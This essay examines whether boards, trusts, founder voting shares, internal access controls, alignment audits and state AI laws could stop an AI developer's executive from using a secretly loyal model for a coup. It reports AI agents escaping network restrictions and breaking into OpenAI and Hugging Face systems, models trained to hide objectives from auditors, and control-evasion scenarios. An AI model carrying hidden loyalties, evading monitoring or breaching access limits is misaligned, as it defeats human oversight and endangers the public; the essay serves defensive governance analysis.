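A board of directors could stop a corporate coup before any government or rival developer knew of it, if the directors learned of the plan in time and people inside the company obeyed them. Delaware law, which governs OpenAI and Anthropic, gives the board ultimate authority over a company's business. The board appoints the chief executive and can usually dismiss him by a simple majority. Each director may inspect the company's records for purposes related to the role. Mergers and changes to the charter need the board's approval, and the board can reserve other decisions for itself, such as whether to start a very large training run or sign a military contract.

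Shareholders elect directors, vote on mergers and can sue directors who breach their duties, but they can't give the chief executive orders. OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests with a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a minimum stake can sue to enforce this duty, so a member of the public who feared a coup couldn't bring such a suit.

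A board needs more than legal authority to restrain a company's leader. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) argue that control requires identifiable people with enough information, authority, independence and time to step in while they can still change the outcome. They treat a power to stop something as unproven until someone has used or tested it. The best-known test at an AI developer came in November 2023, when OpenAI's directors removed Sam Altman as chief executive and found that they also needed staff and investors to accept their decision.

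### How OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman and took him back

At the time, a non-profit controlled OpenAI. The non-profit had no shareholders, and its directors chose their own successors. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to the company but had no seat on the board. Three of the six directors worked at OpenAI. They were Altman, the chief executive, Greg Brockman, the president, and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, were outsiders.

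On 17 November Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chairman. They announced that Altman had been "not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had made it harder for them to do their job, but they gave no examples. Brockman resigned the same day.

Three days later Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said he would hire Altman and Brockman to run a new AI research team. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to join them unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. According to the letter, Microsoft had promised jobs to all of them. The signatories included Sutskever and Mira Murati, whom the board had just made interim chief executive. Many employees also had money at stake, since investors were about to buy some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86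 billion. By 22 November OpenAI had announced an agreement for Altman to return under a new board of D'Angelo, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers.

The four directors had the legal power to fire Altman but almost no leverage. They could have refused to resign, but they would have been left running a company with few researchers. Altman owned no shares in OpenAI, so his leverage came from the employees who would leave with him and from Microsoft, which supplied OpenAI's money and computing power and could hire those employees.

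Later accounts explain why the directors were so badly prepared. Toner told *The TED AI Show* podcast in May 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release on Twitter and that Altman had given the directors inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. She said they kept their plan secret because they expected him to do everything he could to undermine them once he suspected it. Sutskever testified in October 2025, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that he had sent the outside directors a 52-page memo about Altman's conduct. Much of its evidence came from Murati, and Sutskever hadn't checked it with the other people involved. He had waited at least a year for a board on which Altman's allies weren't a majority. He hadn't expected employees to feel strongly either way, and he called the process rushed.

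The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the episode for the new board. According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary, WilmerHale found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from worries about product safety or the pace of development. It also found that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct hadn't required his removal. The firm noted that the directors had acted quickly, without warning important stakeholders, making a full inquiry or hearing Altman's side. The review is useful evidence but not conclusive, because the new board commissioned it and published only a summary.

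A board that suspected its chief executive of planning a coup would face the same dilemma. Consulting staff, investors and the executive would warn a possible plotter, but acting in secret might surprise the people whose support the directors needed. The directors could ease the problem by agreeing in advance what evidence they would publish after an emergency dismissal, who would take over, and how they would brief the company's main suppliers.

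The events of 2023 are weaker evidence of how employees would react to an actual plot. OpenAI's staff saw a popular leader facing an unexplained accusation, and they would probably have behaved differently if the board had shown them training records proving that an AI system was secretly loyal to him. They also had leverage only because OpenAI needed them. Once AI does most of the research, a walkout will be less of a threat both to a board that dismisses a popular executive and to an executive who defies his board. The outcome will then depend on whether the company's AI systems take instructions from its lawful leadership or from the executive personally.

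### OpenAI since the 2025 recapitalisation

When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, its non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of a new public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group. Microsoft held about 27 per cent, and employees and other investors held the rest. But only the Foundation can appoint or remove the Group's directors, so neither Microsoft nor the other investors can vote out Sam Altman, the chief executive.

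The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, agreed not to oppose the change after OpenAI made commitments to them. On questions of safety and security, the Group's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A safety and security committee of the Foundation can require precautions, including halting a model's release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair cannot be a director of the Group but may attend its board meetings. OpenAI must also notify the attorneys general of significant changes to its governance.

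These terms fix part of what went wrong in 2023. The committee has a defined task and a right to information, and it can stop a release without dismissing anyone. But its clearest power is over releases, and a chief executive who wanted to use AI for a coup could start by deploying it internally. The committee could still obstruct him later, because a model secretly loyal to him would have to be deployed outside the company before the army could use it.

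The Foundation is less independent of the company than the legal structure suggests. When the reorganisation took effect, the two boards had the same members, including Altman, except that the computer scientist Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, sat only on the Foundation's. The people who could remove the Group's directors were therefore mostly those same directors. OpenAI undertook that, within a year, at least two Foundation directors, counting Kolter's position, would not sit on the Group's board. Two such directors could provide some independent scrutiny, but they would be far short of a majority.

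### Anthropic's trust and its founders' share

Anthropic has tried to make the choice of directors independent of investors and management. In 2023 it created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which it describes as an independent body of five trustees with no financial interest in the company. The trust owns a single share, called Class T, whose only important use is to elect and remove directors, and it now elects four of the seven.

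Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Before the listing, it gave its seven co-founders a special share, called Class F. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* had reported in August that Anthropic's leaders would hold extra votes for the first time. According to Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026), the share carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on almost everything shareholders decide, including the election of the three directors whom the trust doesn't choose. The company can't dilute the share by issuing more stock, and it lapses once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

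The founders' voting power depends little on how much of the company they own. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists about 240 million ordinary shares for each founder. Together they own roughly 13 per cent of the shares outstanding at the listing. All seven have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity, which would leave them with less than 3 per cent of the shares but still 50.1 per cent of the vote.

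Each of the seven founders has one vote on how to use the special share, so Dario Amodei, the chief executive, needs three of the other six to agree with him. If the founders can't reach a majority, the share's votes split in the same proportions as the public's. This limits a single leader's power, but the limit would weaken as founders left. If only three remained, including Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president, the two of them could control most shareholder decisions by voting together.

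The trust also cannot dismiss Amodei directly. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that its power is over who sits on the board. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) adds that, under the prospectus, the trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management. To remove him against his will, they would have to persuade their four directors to vote for it, or replace those who refused.

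That route depends on the trust filling its board seats. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) found in early October that one of the trust's four seats had been empty since May. The board then had three directors chosen by the trust and three who weren't, so a motion to dismiss Amodei, the chief executive, could have failed on a tied vote. On most other questions, he would have broken the tie.

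As of October, Anthropic's charter let the company convert the trust's share into an ordinary one only if the trustees and large majorities of several classes of shareholder agreed. But Anthropic had said in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could alter the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The trust agreement presumably contains those terms, but loops noted that it was still unpublished. Mowshowitz (2026) read the prospectus and concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees other than the founders have a separate class of shares, Class E, with votes on specified protections.

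The trust is therefore a strong check on outside investors and on a chief executive who has lost his colleagues' support. It is a weaker check on a chief executive backed by the other founders and most of the staff, as Altman was in 2023. The employees' votes should still make a plot harder, because the plotter would have to give hundreds or thousands of people a reason to weaken the trust. That protection will fade if AI leaves the company with only a small and loyal workforce.

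Mowshowitz also thinks the trust looks more like a good-governance body than an AI safety one. In October its trustees were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health organisation, the national security specialist Richard Fontaine, the former central banker Ben Bernanke and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. One seat was vacant. This may matter less for coups than for misaligned AI, because recognising a grab for power takes political judgement, which several of these trustees ought to have. But none of them could search a model for a hidden loyalty without expert help.

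### Google, Meta and xAI

Google's parent company, Alphabet, has no trust or foundation above it. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold a little over half the votes through shares with ten votes each. The board can dismiss Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, and Pichai can dismiss Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind. Page and Brin can replace the board if they act together. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 that DeepMind had spent years asking Google for more independence, including a separate legal structure, and that the talks had ended that year without success. Unlike at the other developers, the people with the most votes at Google don't run the company day to day, so a manager who plotted alone would also have to contend with the founders.

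Mark Zuckerberg is both Meta's chief executive and its controlling shareholder. He owns about 13 per cent of the company and controls 60 per cent of the votes, according to *Elon Musk’s Plan to Keep Complete Control of SpaceX After Its Public* (2026). Meta's directors could formally dismiss him, but he could then use his votes to replace them with directors who would reappoint him. After voting to dismiss him, the board would therefore have to enforce the dismissal until a court or the government intervened.

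xAI now belongs to Musk's rocket company SpaceX, as Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) reported a month before SpaceX's stock-market listing in June 2026. Musk is SpaceX's chief executive, chief technology officer and chairman. investingLive (2026) took his voting power from the filing: he held 93.6 per cent of the Class B shares, which carry ten votes each, and 85.1 per cent of all votes. Going public hardly changed this. SpaceX raised $75 billion at a valuation of about $1.77 trillion, and even if every share it sold was new, his part of the vote would have fallen only to about 84 per cent.

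SpaceX shields its leader more than Meta does because it limits the board's own power. Boards usually keep the formal authority to remove a chief executive even where founders have extra votes, according to the Reuters reporters Wang and Binnie. At SpaceX, only the Class B shareholders can remove Musk as chief executive, chairman or director. Fortune (2026), drawing on a protest from public pension officials, wrote that he can lose his job only if he votes for his own removal. Levine, DiNapoli and Frost objected in their *Letter to SpaceX re: IPO* that public shareholders would bear most of the financial risk without a matching say in who ran the company.

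In early 2024, Musk wrote that he wanted about 25 per cent of the votes at Tesla, his car company, before it became a leader in AI. He argued that this would be enough to give him influence while still letting other shareholders overturn his decisions, a power that SpaceX's other shareholders lack.

The table shows the situation after Anthropic's listing. The last column covers only bodies with a specific duty to oversee safety. Google, Meta and xAI have also signed a White House accord that provides for a board committee, but the accord is not legally binding.

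| Developer | Who can remove the leader | Who controls the votes | Body with a safety mandate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The Group's board, whose members the Foundation can replace | The Foundation, for the election of directors | The Foundation's safety and security committee, which can halt releases |
| Anthropic | The board, after the trust replaces up to four of seven directors if necessary | The trust for four directors; seven founders, with 50.1%, for most other matters | The board's safety and risk committee |
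| Google | Alphabet's board | Page and Brin, with a little over 50% | No separate body above management |
| Meta | The board in form; in practice only Zuckerberg | Zuckerberg, with about 60% | No separate body above management |
| xAI (SpaceX) | Class B shareholders, meaning Musk | Musk, with about 85% before the listing | No separate body above management |

### Whether founder control makes a coup easier

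Founders defend their extra votes as a way to protect the company's purpose. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), Anthropic's prospectus described its co-founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The extra votes do give some protection against coups, because a rich plotter, or a government acting through a friendly investor, can't buy control of Anthropic on the stock market. Founders who don't fear for their jobs can also refuse a profitable contract for AI that obeys a president personally.

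But the same votes protect the founders from everyone else. The added risk depends on how many people must agree. Four of Anthropic's seven founders have to vote together, and Page has to agree with Brin, while Zuckerberg and Musk can each act alone. So the danger is greatest where the controlling shareholder also runs the company and can direct its AI, because no superior or equal can block a plotter in that position.

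Investors without votes can still restrain a company's leader by refusing to provide money, but this works slowly. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments in September 2026, and had committed to $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, mostly for computing. It therefore depends on future income and perhaps on new capital. But only $69.8 billion of those commitments falls due within a year, about half of the cash and short-term investments it held before the listing. If AI research sped up sharply, a chief executive could do a great deal before investors' refusal to provide money began to hurt the company.

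Suppliers of computing power could act faster, because in an emergency they could cut off a company whose leader had defied his board. Amazon and Google each own Anthropic shares worth more than $100 billion, but most of their influence probably comes from the data centres they rent to it, since their shares carry no general votes. SpaceX also has a contract worth $1.25 billion a month to provide Anthropic with computing power, according to Axios. A supplier that develops AI itself could use the threat of a cutoff to influence a competitor, which would make the two developers less independent than they look.

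### What directors get to see

Directors mostly learn about a company from the executives they are supposed to supervise. OpenAI's board learned of ChatGPT's launch only after the company had released it to the public. An AI system's secret loyalty would be far harder to notice, because the chief executive might be the only person who knew of it, and the reports directors received might show no sign of it.

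Some of Anthropic's arrangements address part of this problem. According to loops, the company must tell the trust before it takes certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. This rule would help if an executive tried to hand a model to an ally, but only if the executive obeyed it. It does little to stop an executive who keeps the model in the company and changes whom it serves.

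Directors may also have too little time to supervise the company. The two members of Anthropic's safety and risk committee are Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Part-time directors can supervise a company that changes over years. But if automated research made three years of progress in four months, as Davidson thinks it might, a board that met every three months would have more than two years of progress to catch up on at each meeting.

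Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that a developer record each important decision before anyone acts on it. The record would list who made the decision, the evidence, and anyone who objected beforehand. The records would also cover the standing instructions that AI agents carry out. The objector's pay and promotion shouldn't depend on the decision going ahead. A board that received these records directly could see that a change to a model's training had skipped the usual objections, a possible sign of a plot. But a plotter wouldn't record his own secret order, so the directors would also need logs he couldn't edit and their own technical staff to read them.

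Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers share information about what their models can do and how they use their computing power. Directors could ask about a large block of computing time that nobody in the company could explain, even if they understood little about the model it produced.

### What a dismissal leaves in place

When a board dismisses a chief executive, he loses his office and his authority to sign contracts, but his passwords work until someone cancels them. In November 2023, two days after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, he returned to the company's office to negotiate and had to wear a visitor's badge, so the company could at least control who entered its office. A chief executive who had prepared for dismissal might have secret accounts, a copy of a model's weights, or a few administrators who would still give him access to the company's systems.

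He might also have left AI agents running. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that an agent can keep carrying out an instruction long after the person who gave it has moved on. If he had told thousands of agents to keep preparing the next model, the directors would have to find and cancel those orders, possibly with the help of the same AI. A model secretly loyal to him would be worse, because it would keep serving him whoever ran the company.

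If the directors announce the dismissal before cutting off the leader's access, a plotter has hours or days to use whatever access he has left. They would do better to have security staff block his accounts and pause the agents he had instructed just before telling him. That requires controls that work against the most senior person in the company, and security staff who will take such an order from the board. For this reason, Davidson and colleagues recommend security that holds against senior executives.

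The directors also need to know whom to put in charge. OpenAI had two interim chief executives in the days before Altman returned, and the first, Murati, joined the campaign to bring him back. If directors dismiss a leader over a suspected plot, the leader's deputies may be witnesses, accomplices or both.

### When the board belongs to the small group

A board cannot protect against a coup that its own members support. At SpaceX, Musk can elect and remove directors and fill vacancies, so they would find it easier to go along with him than to act against him. At Anthropic, the chief executive's sister, Daniela Amodei, chairs the board. Stock-exchange rules normally require independent directors to oversee nominations, but they exempt companies controlled by a single shareholder or group. According to The Standard, Anthropic has used this exemption to put her on the committee that oversees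 nominations. A director who opposed the chief executive would therefore have to challenge her as well, though none of this suggests that she or anyone else at Anthropic is planning a coup.

Directors might also join a coup gradually. They could accept that the chief executive needed sole access to a dangerous model for security reasons, then that government oversight threatened the company's mission, and finally that nobody else could safely hold so much power. A board that shares its leader's beliefs may approve each step in good faith. OpenAI's rule that directors consider only the mission on safety questions would not protect against this, because a board could sincerely believe that the mission required keeping control from the state.

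Bodies above the board pose the same risk to a lesser degree. If Anthropic's trustees decide by majority, three trustees can choose four directors, and those four can choose the person who commands the company's AI. The trustees have no models of their own and no obvious way to profit, so they are unlikely to plot themselves. They are more likely to be targeted by someone who wants to install a chief executive. Under the arrangement Anthropic described in 2023, trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors, so a group that gained a majority could keep it by choosing like-minded replacements.

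## Can controls inside a company bind its own executives?

A board can restrain a chief executive only if it learns in time what he is doing with the company's AI. Access rules, logs and audits could reveal this, but the engineers and security staff who run them normally answer to the chief executive, so these controls bind him only if they keep working after he orders someone to switch them off.

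### Why internal deployment matters

A developer's strongest AI exists inside the company before anywhere else. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, published *AI Behind Closed Doors* in April 2025. In it, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expected developers to keep a growing number of their best systems for internal use, some for the systems' whole working lives. Such a system can do AI research, the company's scarcest and most valuable labour, and selling the system might help competitors catch up.

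Customers, journalists and researchers can also test a model once it is publicly released, and its maker has a reputation to protect. Stix and colleagues pointed out that companies have weaker reasons to test a model that only their own staff use, and may learn what it can do only by using it. The internal version may lack some safeguards and may have access to computing clusters, the company's code and the training of its own successor. They acknowledged that the public knew very little about how companies manage internal deployment, and considered this part of the problem.

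An incident at xAI shows why outside users help in detecting misuse of a model. Grok 3 had a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that comes before every user's request. According to Stix and colleagues, the prompt at one point included an instruction to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation, and an xAI engineer seemingly confirmed this. The incident doesn't show that Musk ordered the change. But because Grok was a public product, outsiders could notice the instruction and complain. If an employee told an internal model to favour his own interests, no customer would see the result.

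Automated research would widen the gap between what a company has and what outsiders know it has. Stix and colleagues gave an example in which algorithms normally become three times as efficient each year, and automating research raises this to nine times. The company would then make a normal year's progress in half a year (solving 9ᵗ = 3 gives t = 1/2), and a quarterly report to a regulator would cover as much progress as six months did before. Because all of this progress could come from better software, nobody outside would see new data centres or unusual orders for chips.

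### A scenario of privileged access

Stix and colleagues describe an executive who, with a few trusted researchers, gets unrestricted access to the company's next AI system. This might not look suspicious, since a company that fears leaks has a good reason to keep the group small. The members start using the system for their own purposes, either deliberately or by gradually drifting away from harmless uses. It writes persuasive material for them, finds people's psychological weaknesses and plans elaborate schemes. Corporate abuse usually leaves a paper trail and requires subordinates, whom this group doesn't need. If the army depends on AI by then, the group could follow the routes to a coup described in *AI-Enabled Coups*.

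Because the scenario borrows its last steps, it adds little evidence that a coup is likely. It is useful mainly because it starts the plot with an ordinary management decision about who gets the new model first. A company can give access to all its staff, to selected teams or to a few leaders. Stix and colleagues thought that limiting access to a few leaders would leave little or no meaningful oversight, especially if everyone involved had signed a strict confidentiality agreement.

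Stix and colleagues recommend that each company write an internal usage policy stating which people and AI systems may use a model, and for what. A new oversight board would make the final decisions on internal deployment, with a technical team to help it monitor use. The board could review usage every day, order further tests and pass information to the government. They leave open whether its members would be employees, outsiders or government officials. This choice matters a great deal if the board must restrain a chief executive, because he could replace or promote employees.

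This advice conflicts with that of Davidson and colleagues on one point. Stix and colleagues want companies to narrow access as models become more capable, which makes theft and careless misuse less likely. Davidson and colleagues want employees and auditors to keep access to AI that can do AI research, so that no one can create a sophisticated secret loyalty that others can't detect. Where a capability is too dangerous to share, Davidson and colleagues recommend wider access to the logs, which would partly satisfy both aims. The worst arrangement would leave both instructing the models and reading the logs to the same small group.

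### Which act each control is meant to prevent

An executive might try to use a company's ordinary AI for a coup despite the company's rules. Developers already monitor what users ask and train models to refuse harmful requests, and Davidson and colleagues want developers to apply the same techniques to coups. But Davidson and colleagues doubt this will be enough, because much of a plotter's work would look innocent. Lobbying is legal, for example, and finding a flaw in a computer system is also the first step in fixing it. The requests may look suspicious only when someone reads months of them together.

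The company would log what each person asks the AI to do so that reviewers could later look for patterns of this piecemeal misuse, taking the person's job into account. In April 2025 Stix and colleagues cited evidence that companies were not yet monitoring internal use. Events in 2026 showed that logs can be useful but that reviewers may read them too late. Between May and July, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and testing got round network restrictions and broke into parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but didn't understand its significance until an audit in July. Anthropic then searched about 141,000 records of its tests and found three incidents, later four, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

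An executive's misuse of AI could be as hard to recognise in the logs as the attack on Hugging Face was, though the comparison is limited because no human directed the attack's individual steps. An executive would also have more influence over who reads the logs. He should therefore be unable to edit them, and their reviewers should report to someone else.

Limits on models without safeguards are meant to stop an executive from using a version that refuses nothing. A company could make such a model available only through an interface that logs every request, or only when several people agree. Davidson and colleagues also suggest not training these models at all, which would be the safest option because an executive would have none to demand. But a developer's researchers constantly retrain models for legitimate experiments, and some of that retraining could weaken the safeguards. Davidson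 and colleagues say more research is needed on how to defend against this. Stix and colleagues want security strong enough that no employee can carry out a large retraining run unmonitored.

Requiring several people to approve a decision is meant to stop anyone from acting alone. Stix and colleagues point to the rules for nuclear weapons, which require two people to act together. Such a rule helps more when the approvers decide independently. Suppose three people must approve a change, and each would refuse an executive's improper request half the time. If they decide independently, the request would be approved one time in eight. If two of them always follow the first, it would be approved half the time, even though the rule still requires three approvals.

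Separation of duties prevents one team, or the person who commands it, from controlling the whole process that produces a model. For example, one group might choose the training data while others train, test and release the model. Davidson and colleagues want different human teams to keep control of these stages even after AI can do all the work. Code review, in which several people read all the code used to develop a model, is meant to stop anyone from slipping in changes the others would reject. AI will probably do much of this reading, so the model that reviews the code should not be the one that wrote it.

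Another control reveals whether someone has altered a finished model. Immediately after training, the company computes a short digital fingerprint from the model's weights. Even a small change to the weights changes the fingerprint. The company stores copies of the fingerprint in several safe places so that people can check later that the model in use is the one that passed the tests. This prevents an executive from secretly swapping or altering a model after its approval, though it can't show whether the model was sound to begin with. The protection is much stronger if someone outside the company holds one of the copies.

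Whistleblower channels are meant to stop an executive from silencing someone who has discovered a plot. They matter most when other controls have failed, but they work only if someone has seen the evidence. Davidson and colleagues also propose that the AI alert independent people when someone asks it to help with a coup. This could work even if no employee knew of the request, but not if the model was secretly loyal to the person making it.

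Finally, Davidson and colleagues want a designated team to test all these controls together by trying, under realistic conditions, to obtain an unrestricted model and to plant a secret loyalty in a model. Since senior executives are the greatest danger, the team should start with the permissions an executive actually has. A test from a junior engineer's account would provide little evidence of whether the company could restrain its leader.

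### What audits for hidden objectives have found

An alignment audit searches a model for hidden aims, and is the main defence against a secret loyalty that someone has already planted. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere tested such audits in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model with the hidden objective of getting high scores from the automated graders used in its training, even where these rewarded strange habits. Four teams then examined the model without knowing the objective.

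Three teams identified it, all with access to the model's weights and training data. The fourth team could only put questions to the model, much as a customer can, and failed. This supports giving auditors deep access, but four teams are too few to show how much each kind of access contributed or how reliably another team would succeed.

AI investigators have done less well on the same problem. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), Bricken, Wang and colleagues reported that an AI agent working alone found the hidden objective in 13 per cent of its attempts. Combining the findings of many parallel investigations raised the success rate to 42 per cent. The second figure is more relevant because a company could run many investigations, but it still means missing the objective more than half the time.

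*AuditBench* (Sheshadri and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of cases, using 56 models that each had one of 14 hidden behaviours and did not admit to it when asked directly. One behaviour was a secret geopolitical loyalty, which is closer to a coup plotter's aim than pleasing a grader is. An AI investigator did best with tools that questioned the model in many different ways, while tools for reading the model's internal workings helped less. This is consistent with the earlier experiment, in which the successful human teams could also search the training data. Audits were harder when the researchers had trained the models more thoroughly not to confess.

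In these experiments, the researchers knew there was something to find and didn't obstruct the search. An executive with thousands of AI researchers could put far more effort into concealment and could refuse to hand over the data. But real auditors would have some advantages, such as more time and the records of a whole development process. The experiments show that audits can find hidden objectives, but not how often they would detect a plot by a company's own leader.

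For this reason, Davidson and colleagues would give auditors the full history of changes to the code and related logs, as well as the code itself and the training data. If a company refused outsiders such access, its own staff could do the deeper audit and outsiders a shallower one. That would protect trade secrets, but the chief executive could then fire the best-informed auditors.

Stix and colleagues propose a different kind of test, which they call a coup evaluation, to measure whether a model is able and willing to help someone seize power. It could reveal weak safeguards in a model that doesn't conceal its behavior. But a secretly loyal model might refuse every request in the test and later help the person it is loyal to, so a company would need both kinds of test.

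### Whether human staff remain a check

Most of these controls depend on a person noticing something wrong and objecting. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that the share of its AI research led by its model Claude, under human supervision, rose from under 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August. This is a rough self-assessment, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

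If the figures are roughly right, Claude led about a quarter of the work in August, so human researchers were still an important check. But how fast that share grows matters more than its level in August, because a company that relies on its engineers to notice a plot could lose much of that protection between annual reviews of its safety policy.

An average also doesn't show which work AI has taken over. An executive who wanted to make a model loyal to him would need AI to lead enough of the steps that shape the model, but not all of the company's research. He would also need no one to look closely at the result. But AI could lead most research without removing the human check if a person still had to approve every change to an important model's training.

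An engineer who writes code knows what it does, but a person supervising an AI researcher may see only the results and the AI's own account of them. Stix and colleagues warn that AI may produce code faster than people can review it. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that developers publish how long they take to build a system and how long they take to check it. If the building time fell sharply while thorough checks took as long as before, outsiders could ask which checks the company had dropped.

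Staff at AI companies have often spoken out. In June 2024, current and former OpenAI employees published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which a California Assembly bill analysis later quoted. They argued that companies have financial reasons to avoid effective oversight, and did not believe "bespoke structures of corporate governance are sufficient to change this". Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and said that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, stayed at the company and said publicly that it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

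These people were warning about dangers their colleagues already discussed openly. Exposing a plot is harder, because someone must first find the evidence. If an executive can give orders directly to AI, there may be no colleague who knows enough to report him.

Davidson and colleagues want employees to keep their influence over AI development even after AI could replace them. Some people would then be paid partly because they could refuse to help with a coup. That protection is worth the expense, but a company that did this alone would have higher costs than its competitors. A law that applied to every developer would remove that disadvantage.

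### What binds developers from outside

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) is the most important American law on this subject in force. It took effect in January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Its main duties apply to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk.

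Stix and colleagues had earlier reviewed more than 20 laws and bills and found that most could be read to cover internal use, but California's law covers it expressly. The developer's framework must describe how it manages risks from internal use and how it stops insiders from changing or moving unreleased model weights without authority. The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another schedule it chooses.

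The law is much less clear about a coup by the company's own executives. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A bloodless coup might not meet either threshold. The incident must also involve particular conduct by the model, such as giving expert help with weapons of mass destruction, evading the control of its developer or user, or carrying out a cyberattack "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". A chief executive who personally directed a cyberattack could argue that it had meaningful human supervision.

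The duty to report incidents has a similar gap. One heading covers unauthorised changes to a model's weights, but only if they lead to death or injury. If the chief executive had approved the change, the company's lawyers might also argue that it was authorised. If staff found a secretly loyal model before it hurt anyone, the company might still have to report it under another heading, which covers models that deceive their developer to get round monitoring. But that heading applies only if the deception shows that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased.

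California also protects certain employees who report a substantial danger to public safety or a breach of the law, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel. According to an analysis for the California Legislature (2025), late amendments removed contractors from this protection, made the assessments of internal use confidential and cut the maximum penalty. Leaving out contractors is a serious weakness, since an executive could give sensitive work to people without legal protection. Confidentiality is easier to defend, because the assessments may describe dangerous capabilities, but the public must then rely on state officials to notice a problem.

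Illinois went further in July 2026 by requiring outside audits. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires independent audits of compliance. An earlier California draft would have required them from 2030, to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. The Illinois law takes effect in January 2027, and its framework and audit duties start in January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

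An engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the governor's signature, describes the audits. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the result. The auditor can read unredacted documents and must assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have real authority. This assessment could reveal that the chief executive routinely overrules the security chief. But the auditor checks only whether the company has followed the law and its own framework, and doesn't have to search the company's models for hidden loyalties. The audit would be more useful if the developer promised such searches in its framework, because the auditor would then check whether it had done them.

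The same version defines a covered employee as one whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who found suspicious training data might not qualify. The penalties are also small for a frontier developer. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) reports fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, enforceable only by the attorney general. Such fines would not deter someone who expected to control the government. The law could still help by making ordinary employees keep records and giving them a legal reason to refuse to lie.

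New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as substantially harmonised. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that all three use the same thresholds for computing power and revenue, but New York adds a minimum of $100 million in computing costs. New York's law therefore probably has much the same gap as California's in covering coups.

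The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to assess serious risks throughout a model's life, report to regulators and protect unreleased weights against insiders. The Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine companies for breaches a year later. But these duties apply to models that a company puts on the European market, so a model that it only uses internally may not be covered. The code names loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation among the risks that signatories must assess, but not a seizure of power by a developer's own leaders.

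Outside evaluators embedded in a company could see more than any of these regulators. In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators permanent access equal to an employee's, and Sam Altman made the same commitment for OpenAI. Embedded evaluators might notice that a team had stopped attending the usual meetings, or that nobody would explain a large training run. But an ordinary employee's access wouldn't reveal a model that only the chief executive and three colleagues could use. To find such a model, the evaluators would need a complete list of the company's models and who can use each one.

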